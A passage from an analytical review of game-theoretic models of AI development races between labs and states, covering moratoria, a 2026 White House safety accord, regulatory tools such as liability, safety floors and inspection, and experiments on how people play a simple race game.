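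The two camps therefore disagree mainly about the size of the danger and of the prize, and much less about the logic. Calling the race a prisoner's dilemma implies that a head start is worth more than the danger it adds, at least to those who decide. Someone who expects AGI to bring a lasting military advantage and thinks a disaster is unlikely will see a prisoner's dilemma, while someone who fears extinction will see the other game.

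Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, which can change the answer even if the danger and the prize stay the same. Suppose both countries develop normally until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. If the work earns nothing before AGI arrives, the country that accelerates first has only one round in which AGI might arrive while it is ahead. After that, it faces the cost c whenever AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, a cost above 0.2 is enough to sustain restraint, compared with 2 when the countries choose only once. At 50 percent, the cost must be above 1. A round represents the time it takes to notice a breach and respond, so this is the same problem as Fudenberg and Koh's hidden lag. Restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, unless the countries also get faster at noticing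 breaches.

Another set of RAND models is more pessimistic about repetition. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma. Economic growth is highest if they cooperate, but sabotage is the dominant choice. Root then adds powerful new weapons that come with AGI breakthroughs, repeated play, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and each makes the contest less stable. Cooperation on nonproliferation becomes possible only when Root includes risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology. In both sets of models, a large enough shared danger can make restraint worthwhile. But Abraham and colleagues' more hopeful result depends on many calm rounds, which a country that fears a strike during the negotiations may not get.

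### When a moratorium serves self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* examines when it would be in two states' own interest to stop racing towards artificial superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. Two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable.

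Each state either races, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pauses, with none. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. Both states lose C in a catastrophe, and C can be larger than 1. The outcome also depends on how far ahead the frontrunner is and on how uncertain the states are about what it takes to build superintelligence.

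An invented example shows how these factors work together. Suppose that only the winner's choice creates danger. In the first case, two evenly matched states each win half the time if they act alike, but a state that races while its rival pauses wins 80 percent of the time. In the second case, a frontrunner wins 98 percent of the time if both states act alike, 80 percent if it pauses while the laggard races, and always if it races while the laggard pauses. The table shows the equilibria for different values of C.

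| | Both race | Both racing and both pausing are equilibria | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level states, W = 1 | C below 1.5 | 1.5 to 7.5 | – | above 7.5 |
| Level states, W = 0.7 | C below 0.75 | 0.75 to 4.95 | – | above 4.95 |
| One far ahead, W = 1 | C below 0.28 | – | 0.28 to 5 | above 5 |

A smaller advantage from winning makes restraint easier because losing to a careful rival is then less frightening. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reaches the same conclusion and also finds that both states are most likely to race when they are nearly level. A state with a large lead will probably win anyway, so racing mostly makes its victory more dangerous, and a weaker fear of catastrophe is enough to make it pause. The laggard can win only by racing while the frontrunner holds back, and it needs a much stronger fear of catastrophe to give up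 that chance. The paper calls this situation, in which only the laggard races, "subversion". It also finds that moderate uncertainty about what superintelligence requires widens the range of conditions in which pausing makes sense, since neither side can count on winning a race.

In this model, a state that "pauses" can still win, so pausing amounts to developing slowly with every precaution. An actual prohibition would be stricter, because nobody could win until it ended, and a frontrunner would have to give up a likely victory for as long as it lasted. The model also assumes that pausing removes all the danger, which makes pausing look better than any real precaution could be.

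The states act on how large they believe C to be, and the paper argues that this belief is growing. It cites open letters, government actions and opinion polls, including one in which 64 percent of Americans said superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. These show widespread concern, but they are weaker evidence of what a government would give up in a contest with a rival. The paper accepts that a moratorium could be in both states' interest and still fail, for example because neither can verify what the other is doing.

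### The case for expecting defection

People who expect developers to race don't have to show that the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In every version of Abraham and colleagues' model, a country does better to accelerate if it believes its rival will. The rival's choice has already created the danger, so holding back would give up the prize without making anyone safer. Tan's argument about pre-emption, described earlier, also relies on the danger being the same whether or not one side holds back.

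Holding back in a stag hunt therefore still requires a good deal of trust. At c = 3 in the earlier table, a country gains 1 by holding back if its rival does the same and loses 2 if its rival accelerates. It should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will accelerate is below one in three. The risk that someone will accelerate grows with the number of developers. If five rivals are each only 10 percent likely to accelerate, the chance that at least one does is 41 percent.

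No one can count on punishment later either, since whoever builds AGI first may be beyond its reach. Rivals also keep announcing plans to go faster. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, points out that shortly after the October 2025 call for a prohibition, the head of China's Alibaba announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with over $53 billion in investment. It warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

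This is a strong argument against trusting a rival's word, but it depends on the danger being the same whether or not one developer holds back, which isn't true for a clear leader. In the model of Fudenberg and Koh, nobody is above the threshold while the leader stays on it and its rival is still catching up, so the leader's restraint creates a period of safety. If the hazard is above the upper boundary, that safety is worth the lost ground even against a rival that never slows. The frontrunner in the moratorium example pauses for a similar reason. The argument is also much weaker if developers can check on each other, which is why Abraham and colleagues, who think current incentives favour acceleration, recommend ways to verify commitments. A larger danger also favours restraint. At c = 10, a country should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than 80 percent likely to accelerate.

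### One lab's restraint against a rule for all

Gan measures how much a single lab can achieve by slowing down. In the baseline, three labs each put 50 percent of their compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. One lab then commits to a lower share, and the other two choose their best responses.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three kept to the same share | Part of the common rule's reduction achieved |
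| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

In the first row, most of the improvement comes from the lab's own restraint, because its research had accounted for a third of the danger. If its rivals hadn't reacted, the chance of catastrophe would have fallen to about 61 percent, so their slowing lowers it by only another 4 points.

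By Gan's formulas, the lab would arrive about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from one third to about 1 percent. Its expected payoff would drop by about a fifth, even counting its better chance of survival, while each rival's would roughly double. A lab that cared about the public might still accept this loss, but its shareholders probably would not.

When one lab holds back, each rival becomes more likely to win and so has more to lose in a catastrophe, which makes speed less attractive. But a head start shifts a lab's odds most when its chance of winning is close to one half. Two evenly matched labs start there, so restraint by one moves its rival away from the point where speed helps most, and the rival always slows. With three or more labs, each starts below one half, and restraint by one moves the others closer to it. They therefore slow in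 response to a small step only if the prize is above the threshold given earlier, N(N − 2) times the business a lab keeps anyway.

Gan's baseline, with three labs and a prize worth three times that business, lies exactly on the boundary, so a very small step toward restraint by one lab would not change its rivals' willingness to delay. If that lab holds back almost completely, each rival's chance of winning rises to almost one half. The fear of losing so much then outweighs the stronger competition between them, and each rival requires a smaller hazard reduction to accept another month of delay, about 7.5 percent instead of 8.3.

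Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic, finding that rivals respond to a credible commitment to restraint by slowing down too. In the earlier example with a public lab that spends only 10 percent of its resources on speed, the two private firms cut their share from 25 to 22 percent. A firm's carelessness does harm in that example only if the firm wins, so when a rival's restraint makes a firm more likely to win, the firm also becomes more likely to suffer from its own haste. In Gan's model, research is dangerous whether or not the lab wins, which removes this reason to slow down.

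The two models differ less on how much one developer can achieve alone. In the example, the risk of doom falls from 25 to just under 20 percent if one firm limits itself, and to 10 percent if all three firms keep to the same limit. One firm's restraint achieves about a third of what the common limit would, close to Gan's 27 to 30 percent. Neither result supports the fear that rivals would cancel out one firm's restraint, but both suggest that restraint by one firm would achieve much less than a common limit.

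Gan also argues that the three labs would not keep a voluntary pledge to stay at the common share that is best for them jointly. At that share, a month of delay removes only 0.25 percent of hazard, far less than a racing lab requires. But in Gan's model, each lab chooses one share for the whole takeoff period, so none can promise to stay slow only while the others do. Fudenberg and Koh show that such conditional promises can hold if the danger is high enough and breaches are detected quickly. Gan's result therefore applies to pledges without monitoring or a planned response to a breach, and the latest industry agreement largely fits that description.

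### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, it asks each company to set up four layers of control:

- in-house controls that track what its models can do and how well aligned they are, for instance where cyberattacks or biological and chemical threats are concerned;
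- an internal team that makes sure these controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board, which reviews what the other layers find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly on safety standards. The text describes them as "committed to doing this" and leaves open the possibility of writing the four layers into law later. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) called the commitment morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The text contains no penalties, and Gan notes that it does not require companies to publish the audit results.

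The accord also sets no limit on the pace of development, though Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk, whose companies signed it, had all backed a slowdown that same month. Gan's model would predict this of labs that want everyone to slow down but would lose by slowing first, but the administration's own wish for speed may explain it just as well.

Gan predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab can still choose its research share and gains as much from speeding up as before. Audits could still lower the risk by making labs do more safety work. If every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, even though the labs would respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent. That is a larger reduction than one lab would achieve through near-complete restraint. With the same safety share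 and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4 percent. The model doesn't include audits, so it can't be used to estimate how much extra safety work they would produce.

The original accord set no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies and the administration's AI task force have since agreed on some, which the White House published on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aim to hold a first compliance review by an independent board committee. The commitments remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a large loophole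 in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, though Desai runs a company that sells accredited audits of this kind and so has a commercial interest in stricter rules about who may do them.

None of the new dates concerns speed, so they don't change Gan's prediction. They could matter more in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where restraint fails if rivals learn too late that a firm has sped up. An auditor inside each company could shorten that delay, but only by measuring how capable the company's unreleased models are and telling the other companies. The accord's auditors will check safety controls, and they don't have to tell rivals what they find.

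## When does regulation secure a safe outcome, and when does it backfire?

The White House accord relies on companies to keep their word. Governments could go further by punishing careless developers or helping careful ones, setting minimum safety standards, changing the price of compute, or making developers pay for the damage they cause. Each measure affects a different part of the payoffs, and several can make things worse if governments target them poorly.

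### Punishing unsafe developers

In the short evolutionary race described earlier, taking away an unsafe team's income for a round changes nothing, because the team keeps its speed and can still win the prize. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) therefore studied punishments that slow a team down, in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. They added a punishing team, which always plays safe. After its rival plays unsafe, the punishing team slows the rival in later rounds, but this also slows the punishing team itself. It might punish the rival by reporting it to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to work with it.

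Suppose that punishment slows both teams by the same amount, x. The unsafe team's speed falls from s to s − x, which is still faster than the punisher, so it still wins. But it takes longer to win, and its payoff per round falls from (1 − p_r)s to about (1 − p_r)(s − x), in the earlier units of B/W. Copying then favours punishing teams over unsafe ones if

1/2 > (1 − p_r)(s/2 + s − x), that is, if p_r > 1 − 1/(3s − 2x).

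At s = 1.5, this boundary is 0.78 without punishment, 0.71 at x = 0.5 and 0.60 at x = 1. At x = 1.5, punishment stops both teams completely and the boundary reaches 0.33, the bottom of the dilemma zone. So punishment can work here even if it slows the punisher as much as the offender. Han and colleagues point out that this is unusual, since punishment in ordinary social dilemmas promotes cooperation only if it harms the punisher much less than the offender.

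Unsafe play doesn't disappear, however. While everyone plays safe, teams that never punish do just as well as punishers and can gradually replace them. Unsafe teams can then return.

A different problem arises when punishment slows the offender a lot and the punisher only a little. Suppose it slows the offender by 1 and the punisher by 0.3. The offender's speed is then 0.5 and the punisher's is 0.7, so the punisher wins the prize. By the paper's formulas, copying then favours punishing teams at every level of risk, even zero. But when the risk is low, the teams would be better off if all were unsafe. At p_r = 0.1, each would get 0.675 instead of 0.5. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

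I would be careful about applying that label to AI. These payoffs count only what the teams earn, and low-risk unsafe play looks beneficial partly because the model treats finishing early as valuable in itself. If a setback could also hurt the public, suppressing unsafe work at p_r = 0.1 might be right.

### Rewarding safe ones

Safe teams can also help one another. A rewarding team always plays safe, and it raises a safe rival's speed by y while lowering its own by x. Copying favours rewarding teams over unsafe ones if p_r > 1 − (1 + y − x)/(3s). Rewards with y = 1 and x = 0.3 lower this boundary from 0.78 to 0.62. Rewards help only if y is greater than x, a condition that does not apply to punishment.

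Rewarding teams are also easy to exploit. A safe team that accepts help and gives none is faster than its helper and takes the whole prize, so rewarding teams stay rare. They can still displace unsafe teams before ordinary safe teams displace them in turn. In the dilemma zone, Han and colleagues find that punishment works at least as well as rewards unless a reward slows the giver a lot and speeds up the recipient by much more. But rewards don't suppress risk-taking when the risk is low. The researchers therefore see rewards as the safer choice while nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and strong sanctions as more suitable when the danger is clearly high, as it is for new aircraft and medical products.

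A government could avoid the free-riding by helping safe teams at its own expense. If it lent them enough compute to outpace the unsafe teams, a safe team would win the race. But the government would have to be able to tell which teams were actually careful.

### Punishing only broken promises

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) restricts punishment to teams that break a promise. Before a race, two teams can commit to playing safe throughout, and the commitment counts only if both make it. A team that openly refuses can play unsafe without penalty. If a team commits and plays unsafe anyway, its rival or an outside institution slows it down.

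The most important strategy in this model is the pledging team. It offers to commit, keeps its word if the rival commits too, and punishes a rival that cheats. If the rival refuses, it plays unsafe. We can compare it with a team that always refuses, ignoring the small cost of making a commitment:

- Two pledging teams are both safe, and each gets 1/2.
- If either team refuses, both are unsafe, and each gets (1 − p_r)s/2.

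Pledging is therefore the better strategy if p_r > 1 − 1/s, the same condition under which the teams are better off all being safe than all being unsafe. Below that level of risk, refusing is better and unsafe work spreads. The regulator doesn't need to know the level of risk, which is a big advantage with a new technology.

Teams that promise and then cheat are harder to deal with. If punishment slows both teams by 1, teams that keep their promise have the advantage over cheats only when p_r is above about 0.60, the same boundary as before. Simulations by Han and colleagues also show some cheating when punishment is inefficient. An institution can do better because it can punish the cheat without slowing the honest team. At s = 1.5, it has to slow the cheat by more than 0.5 for the honest team to win.

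The paper covers only pairs of teams and leaves larger groups to later work, but the comparison extends to N teams if the pledge binds only when everyone signs. If all sign, each gets 1/N. If anyone refuses, all are unsafe and each gets (1 − p_r)s/N. Safe play is therefore favoured when p_r is above 0.33, for any number of teams. Without pledges, copying favours safe play among five teams only when p_r is above 0.94. The drawback of this rule is that a single refusal sends the whole group back to racing.

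Voluntary pledges also protect only the interests of those who make them. If an accident would mostly hurt outsiders, every team might openly refuse to pledge, and nothing in this scheme would stop them.

### When some developers matter more than others

The models so far assume that every team is equally likely to race against any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) instead places teams on networks where each competes with and copies only its neighbours. On a square grid, where every team has the same number of neighbours, the results barely change. On scale-free networks, where a few hubs have many connections and most teams have few, unsafe behaviour is much less common across almost the whole range of risks and speeds, in both short and long races. The effect is stronger when a team's neighbours tend to be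 connected to each other.

A likely reason is that copying eventually hurts an unsafe hub. At s = 1.5 and p_r = 0.6, an unsafe hub gets 0.6 from each race against a safe neighbour. Its neighbours copy it because it does well, and once they are unsafe too, it gets only 0.3 per race. A safe hub gains when unsafe neighbours copy it, because its payoff per race rises from 0 to 0.5.

Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that an unequal industry needs less regulation, and that interventions aimed at a minority of developers could influence all the others. This seems more relevant to the many companies that build on AI than to the handful of frontier labs. Those labs all compete with each other, so they are closer to the original model, where the dilemma remains.

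### A safety floor on the wrong firm

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how a safety floor (a legal minimum level of safety) can lower safety when two firms build a product one after the other. A generalist creates a general-purpose model and brings it to some level of safety. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine, and can make it safer. The firms share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product.

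In the simplest case, revenue equals the final level of safety, the firms split it equally, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.25. The table shows the outcomes under different safety floors.

| Rule | Safety added by the generalist | Final safety | Generalist's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No floor | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
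| Specialist must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Generalist must reach 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a floor, the generalist contributes because the specialist would otherwise stop at 0.25. With a floor of 0.49, the generalist can contribute nothing, because the specialist must reach 0.49 to sell the product. The generalist then saves its whole cost, while revenue falls by only 0.01.

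A floor backfires when it is below the level the firms would have reached without it and the generalist earns more by leaving the work to the specialist. In this example, any floor on the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 meets both conditions. Laufer and colleagues prove that such a floor exists however the revenue is split, as long as both firms get some. The harmful range is narrower if the specialist gets most of the revenue.

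In the full model, the firms bargain over the revenue split after the regulator announces the floor, but this doesn't remove the problem. If they choose the split that equalizes their payoffs under the 0.49 floor, the generalist's share falls to about 26 percent. Each firm then gets 0.125, a third less than without regulation, and safety is still 0.49. Laufer and colleagues find that this floor backfires under four standard bargaining rules.

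In the last row of the table, which is the paper's more hopeful result, floors on both firms double safety and raise both payoffs. The firms couldn't achieve this through an informal promise, because once the generalist had reached 0.5, the specialist would do best to stop at 0.75. That would give the specialist a payoff of 0.313 and the generalist 0.125. Regulation makes the promise credible, so firms have a selfish reason to ask for it.

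In this model, two firms in a supply chain divide the work between them, and neither has a rival. Safety also attracts customers, whereas in most race models it slows a developer down. The result is a good argument against regulating only the companies that apply AI, but it has little bearing on rules for competing labs.

### A safety floor for every lab

Competing labs can undo part of the benefit of a safety floor by racing faster, even if the floor applies to all of them equally. In Gan's calibration, raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent. By Gan's formulas, the chance would fall to about 46 percent if the labs didn't speed up in response.

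The labs would speed up even more if they could. With a quarter of their compute reserved for safety, they put the other three quarters into capability research and leave none for serving customers. A large safety floor therefore also limits their speed, though crudely. A floor of 10 percent leaves more compute available for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 67.5 percent.

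A common rule on pace does far more than the 25 percent safety floor if it can last as long as the labs would jointly choose, but it is not much better than the floor under the earlier 12-month limit on delay. The two policies could also work together, because the labs can't respond to the floor by speeding up if a rule limits their pace.

The floor's benefit depends on labs meeting it with useful research. Gan assumes that safety work becomes less productive as a lab does more of it, but doesn't account for labs relabeling other work as safety or doing poor safety work just to satisfy an inspector. In either case, labs would learn less than the model predicts, and the floor would reduce the danger less.

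### Changing the price of compute

Governments can tax compute, restrict its supply or subsidise it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. When the developers are alike, a higher compute price makes them safer if and only if performance scales faster than safety.

A tax on compute can make AI systems more or less dangerous, depending on how strongly performance and safety each depend on compute. Suppose, for example, that a tax doubles the price of compute, developers buy half as much for both performance and safety research, and a system is more dangerous the further its performance exceeds its safety. If performance grows with the 0.8th power of compute and safety with the 0.4th power, performance falls by 43 percent and safety by only 24 percent, so the system becomes less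 dangerous. If the exponents are swapped, the same tax makes it more dangerous. A regulator would therefore need to know how well safety research scales with compute before deciding whether to tax it, and I doubt anyone knows this precisely.

The effect of a subsidy on safety depends on who gets it. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager find that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make the chance of disaster arbitrarily low. Subsidising the most productive developer is often safer than giving the same money to another developer.

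The 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues gives some intuition for both results. In the earlier three-team example, the leader was 0.2 ahead and chose a safety level of 0.4. Different subsidies would change this as follows:

- One that adds 0.1 to the leader's capability raises its safety level to 0.6.
- The same subsidy to the second team halves the gap and lowers the leader's safety level to 0.2.
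- A subsidy of 0.7 to the second team puts it 0.5 ahead of the old leader, so it wins with full safety.

A modest subsidy to a laggard makes the race closer, while a very large one ends it.

Governments could also subsidise the most careful developer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager find that this typically makes the outcome safer if that developer is much more safety-conscious than its competitors, which in their model means that it believes safety is much harder to achieve than they do. But subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often makes the outcome less safe. This is a problem for governments because nearly every lab presents itself as somewhat more careful than the rest. Subsidising one developer would also concentrate power, which these safety results don't account for.

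### Making the deploying developer liable

In Tan's two-player model, the shared damage D doesn't affect the comparison between leading and following, but a liability that only the deploying developer pays does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calculates how large that liability would have to be.

In the earlier example, deployment costs 1, the AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and an unsafe AGI does damage of 10 to each developer. The follower gets nothing. Without liability, a developer pre-empts its rival once the AGI is worth 1.25. But when the damage to both is counted, the two developers jointly gain from deployment only if the AGI is worth more than (1 + 2 × 0.2 × 10)/0.8, or 6.25.

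If the deploying developer must pay L when its AGI turns out to be unsafe, pre-emption starts at (1 + 0.2L)/0.8, which reaches 6.25 when L is 20. In general, the liability has to be 2D, twice the damage to one developer. By the same reasoning, the liability with n developers would have to be nD plus any damage to the public.

Prize sharing reduces the liability needed to delay pre-emption to 6.25. If the follower gets 10 percent of the AGI's value, a liability of 15 is enough. At 20 percent, a liability of 10 is enough, and at 40 percent, no liability is needed.

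Tan concludes that a liability of 2D eliminates the range where developers rush to deploy at a loss. This holds for their joint payoff if somebody can make good use of the liability payments. But at a value of 6.25 and a liability of 20, the leader and the follower each expect a payoff of −2, and both would prefer that nobody deployed. Liability delays the race to a better time, but developers are still under pressure to deploy first.

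Nobody could sue to collect the money after a global catastrophe, so Tan proposes that developers pay in advance, into an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. They would lose the money if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if no disaster followed.

This deposit rule differs from the formula, which charges a developer only if its AGI is unsafe, a one in five chance. If an uncertified developer is certain to lose its deposit, a deposit of only 4 has the same effect as a liability of 20. But a certified developer loses nothing, so the rule's effectiveness depends on how reliably certification separates safe AGI from unsafe AGI.

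Tan accepts that neither a company nor a state could post a deposit of 2D against global ruin, and sees liability as most useful for disasters that society would survive. A smaller sum still helps; in the example, a liability of 5 raises the value at which pre-emption starts from 1.25 to 2.5. However, a developer that expects winning to bring total dominance may consider the deposit worth paying.

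### An inspectorate that can exclude violators

Between states, there may be no court that can seize a deposit. An international agency could instead inspect developers and exclude any that broke the rules, for example by cutting off their access to chips or customers.

We can add such an agency to the three-lab example at q = 0.9, where going Fast was dominant. Suppose the agency catches each Fast lab with probability d and bars it from the prize, but the danger the lab has created remains. A lab that goes Fast alone now expects 45(1 − d), compared with 33.3 from staying Careful. Staying Careful is therefore better if d is above 0.26. At that level it is also better when one or both rivals are Fast, so Careful becomes dominant.

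The agency needs to catch only 26 percent of violators because a lone Fast lab wins only half the time. If the fastest lab always won, the agency would have to catch 63 percent with three labs and 89 percent with ten. The agency must also be able to enforce its ban. If a caught lab could ignore the ban half the time, the required 26 percent would rise to 52 percent. A state that had already built AGI might be able to ignore the ban altogether, so the agency has to act before anyone wins.

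An agency's threat to exclude a state works only if the state needs what it would lose. The pact that Stafford and Trager study meets this condition because a leader shares discoveries with a laggard that gives up a dangerous line of research. If the laggard breaks the pact, it can lose access to later discoveries.

A leader can sometimes get a laggard to stop racing by sharing knowledge when payments would not work. If the leader paid in instalments, it would have no reason to continue once it was far enough ahead, and a laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. If the leader paid everything at once, the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing, so both have a reason to comply. Stafford and Trager find that such agreements can hold even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

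When the rewards for being first are high, the leader and the laggard can reach a deal only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is too far behind can't force the leader to make a deal. In the model, states with little AI research of their own therefore have less hope of getting one. A pact between two leading states would still leave out any third developer that could catch up.

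The closest precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers states help with civilian nuclear energy if they give up nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps share the technical knowledge. Stafford and Trager note that about 40 countries could develop nuclear weapons but only 9 have done so. They also acknowledge that alliances with nuclear powers contributed to this, and that some critics think civilian help has spread weapons technology.

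Inspection can also backfire near the end of a race. Tan argues that reliable monitoring calms developers when it shows that their rivals are years from AGI. But if it shows that a rival is about to deploy, a laggard may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with prize sharing, so that developers have less to fear from losing.

### Writing the accord into law

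The White House accord leaves open the possibility of turning its four layers of control into law. A law that did only this would most resemble a safety floor on the companies at the top of the supply chain. Punishing companies that ignored their auditors would add the sanctions that the accord lacks. Even with those sanctions, the law would not limit the pace of development, change the price of compute or make developers liable for a catastrophe.

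The best argument for such a law is that most other instruments need auditors too. A deposit that depends on a safety certificate is useless without a trustworthy certifier. A pledge means little if nobody can detect cheating, and a limit on research compute requires someone to measure how much is used. A law that began with audits could add these other measures later.

Gan's objection to the accord also applies to such a law, since every lab would be as eager to speed up as before. The objection is weaker for someone who thinks the danger is much smaller than in Gan's calibration, and that person may see a law that leaves companies free to choose their speed as a sensible compromise.

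Which companies the law covers would also matter. Laufer and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act distinguishes general-purpose developers from other companies by amount of computation, while California's SB 1047, which did not pass, also used the amount of money a company had invested. In their example with one generalist and three specialists, a safety floor on the generalist alone makes all three products slightly safer. Floors on both the generalist and the specialists preserve that gain and make the least safe product safer still. A law limited to the accord's signatories would not produce this second improvement.

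Unlike even a well-kept voluntary accord, legislation could set a common limit on the pace of AI development without competitors having to agree on one among themselves. Gan notes that regular meetings of the accord's signatories to set safety standards may already raise antitrust concerns, and a private agreement to slow down would be riskier still.

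## How do people and language models play these games?

The earlier sections used assumed payoffs to predict what developers would do. Three projects have instead observed how people or language models play. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* paired strangers online in a simple race between two companies. *Humans Are More Diverse* had language models play the same race and versions with three to five companies. In a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising, groups of people acted as governments and AI companies for hours at a time.

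### Two companies and a £2 prize

Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and 340 of them finished. Each played one race against another participant, in the role of a company seeking "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Neither saw the other's choice until both had chosen. The payoffs per round came from the evolutionary race described earlier:

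| Own choice | Rival is Safe | Rival is Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. It had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, which makes nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied got 50 each.

Only a winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

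### What the payoffs predict

Suppose first that each player is either always Safe or always Unsafe, and that p is the maximum risk. Two Safe players get 59 points each, 50 from the prize and 9 from the rounds. A lone Unsafe player gets 100 + 9 × 2.4 = 121.6 points if there is no setback, and its Safe rival gets 5.4. Two Unsafe players get 68 each if they avoid setbacks. Two comparisons of these payoffs give the thresholds mentioned earlier.

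1. Staying Safe against a Safe rival is better if 59 is more than 121.6(1 − p), that is, if p is above 0.515.
2. Staying Unsafe against an Unsafe rival is better if 68(1 − p) is more than 5.4, that is, if p is below 0.921.

Between these two values, the game is a stag hunt. The next table shows the expected points in each group and the share of Unsafe choices people made from the second round on.

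| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe | People's Unsafe choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 56.4% |

Real players can be less rigid than this. A player who plays Unsafe in the first round and then copies its rival beats an always-Safe rival by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, this player has only a 10 percent chance of a setback and expects about 99 points instead of 59. When Domingos and Han include such copying strategies, always playing Safe is not an equilibrium in any of the three groups.

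At 90 percent, the only remaining equilibrium is to start Safe and then copy the rival. Against an always-Unsafe rival, a player who does this stays half a step behind for the whole race, which is an advantage. After nine rounds, the loser keeps 16.6 points, while the winner can expect only about 12 because of the setback risk. This result depends on the rule that only the winner risks a setback, which doesn't suit AI very well because a company that develops carelessly can have an accident whether or not it is in the lead.

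### People barely reacted to the danger

The evolutionary model with copying strategies predicts a sharp drop in Unsafe choices between maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports that, at the model's main settings, 99.2 percent of choices should be Unsafe at a maximum risk of 10 percent, 98.0 percent at 60 percent and 1.9 percent at 90 percent. People chose Unsafe more than half the time at all three levels.

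Domingos and Han can bring the model much closer to the data by adding a lot of noise. But at the noise level that fits best, a player has only a 62 percent chance of copying a strategy that earns 50 points more than their own, so the payoffs then explain little of what people do.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they found no difference. A player's willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task also did not predict how often that player chose Unsafe.

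People in the 10 percent group played Unsafe more often than the others, and the difference is statistically significant in simple comparisons. However, Domingos and Han added that group after behaviour in the first two had differed from their predictions. About 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The difference is not significant in a regression that controls for nationality and other characteristics.

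### Did falling behind make people less safe?

A rival's last move predicted behaviour better than the size of the danger did. In one of the main regressions, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just chosen it. This fits the idea that careless development spreads because competitors respond to each other. In the preregistered analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline, the link was weaker and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

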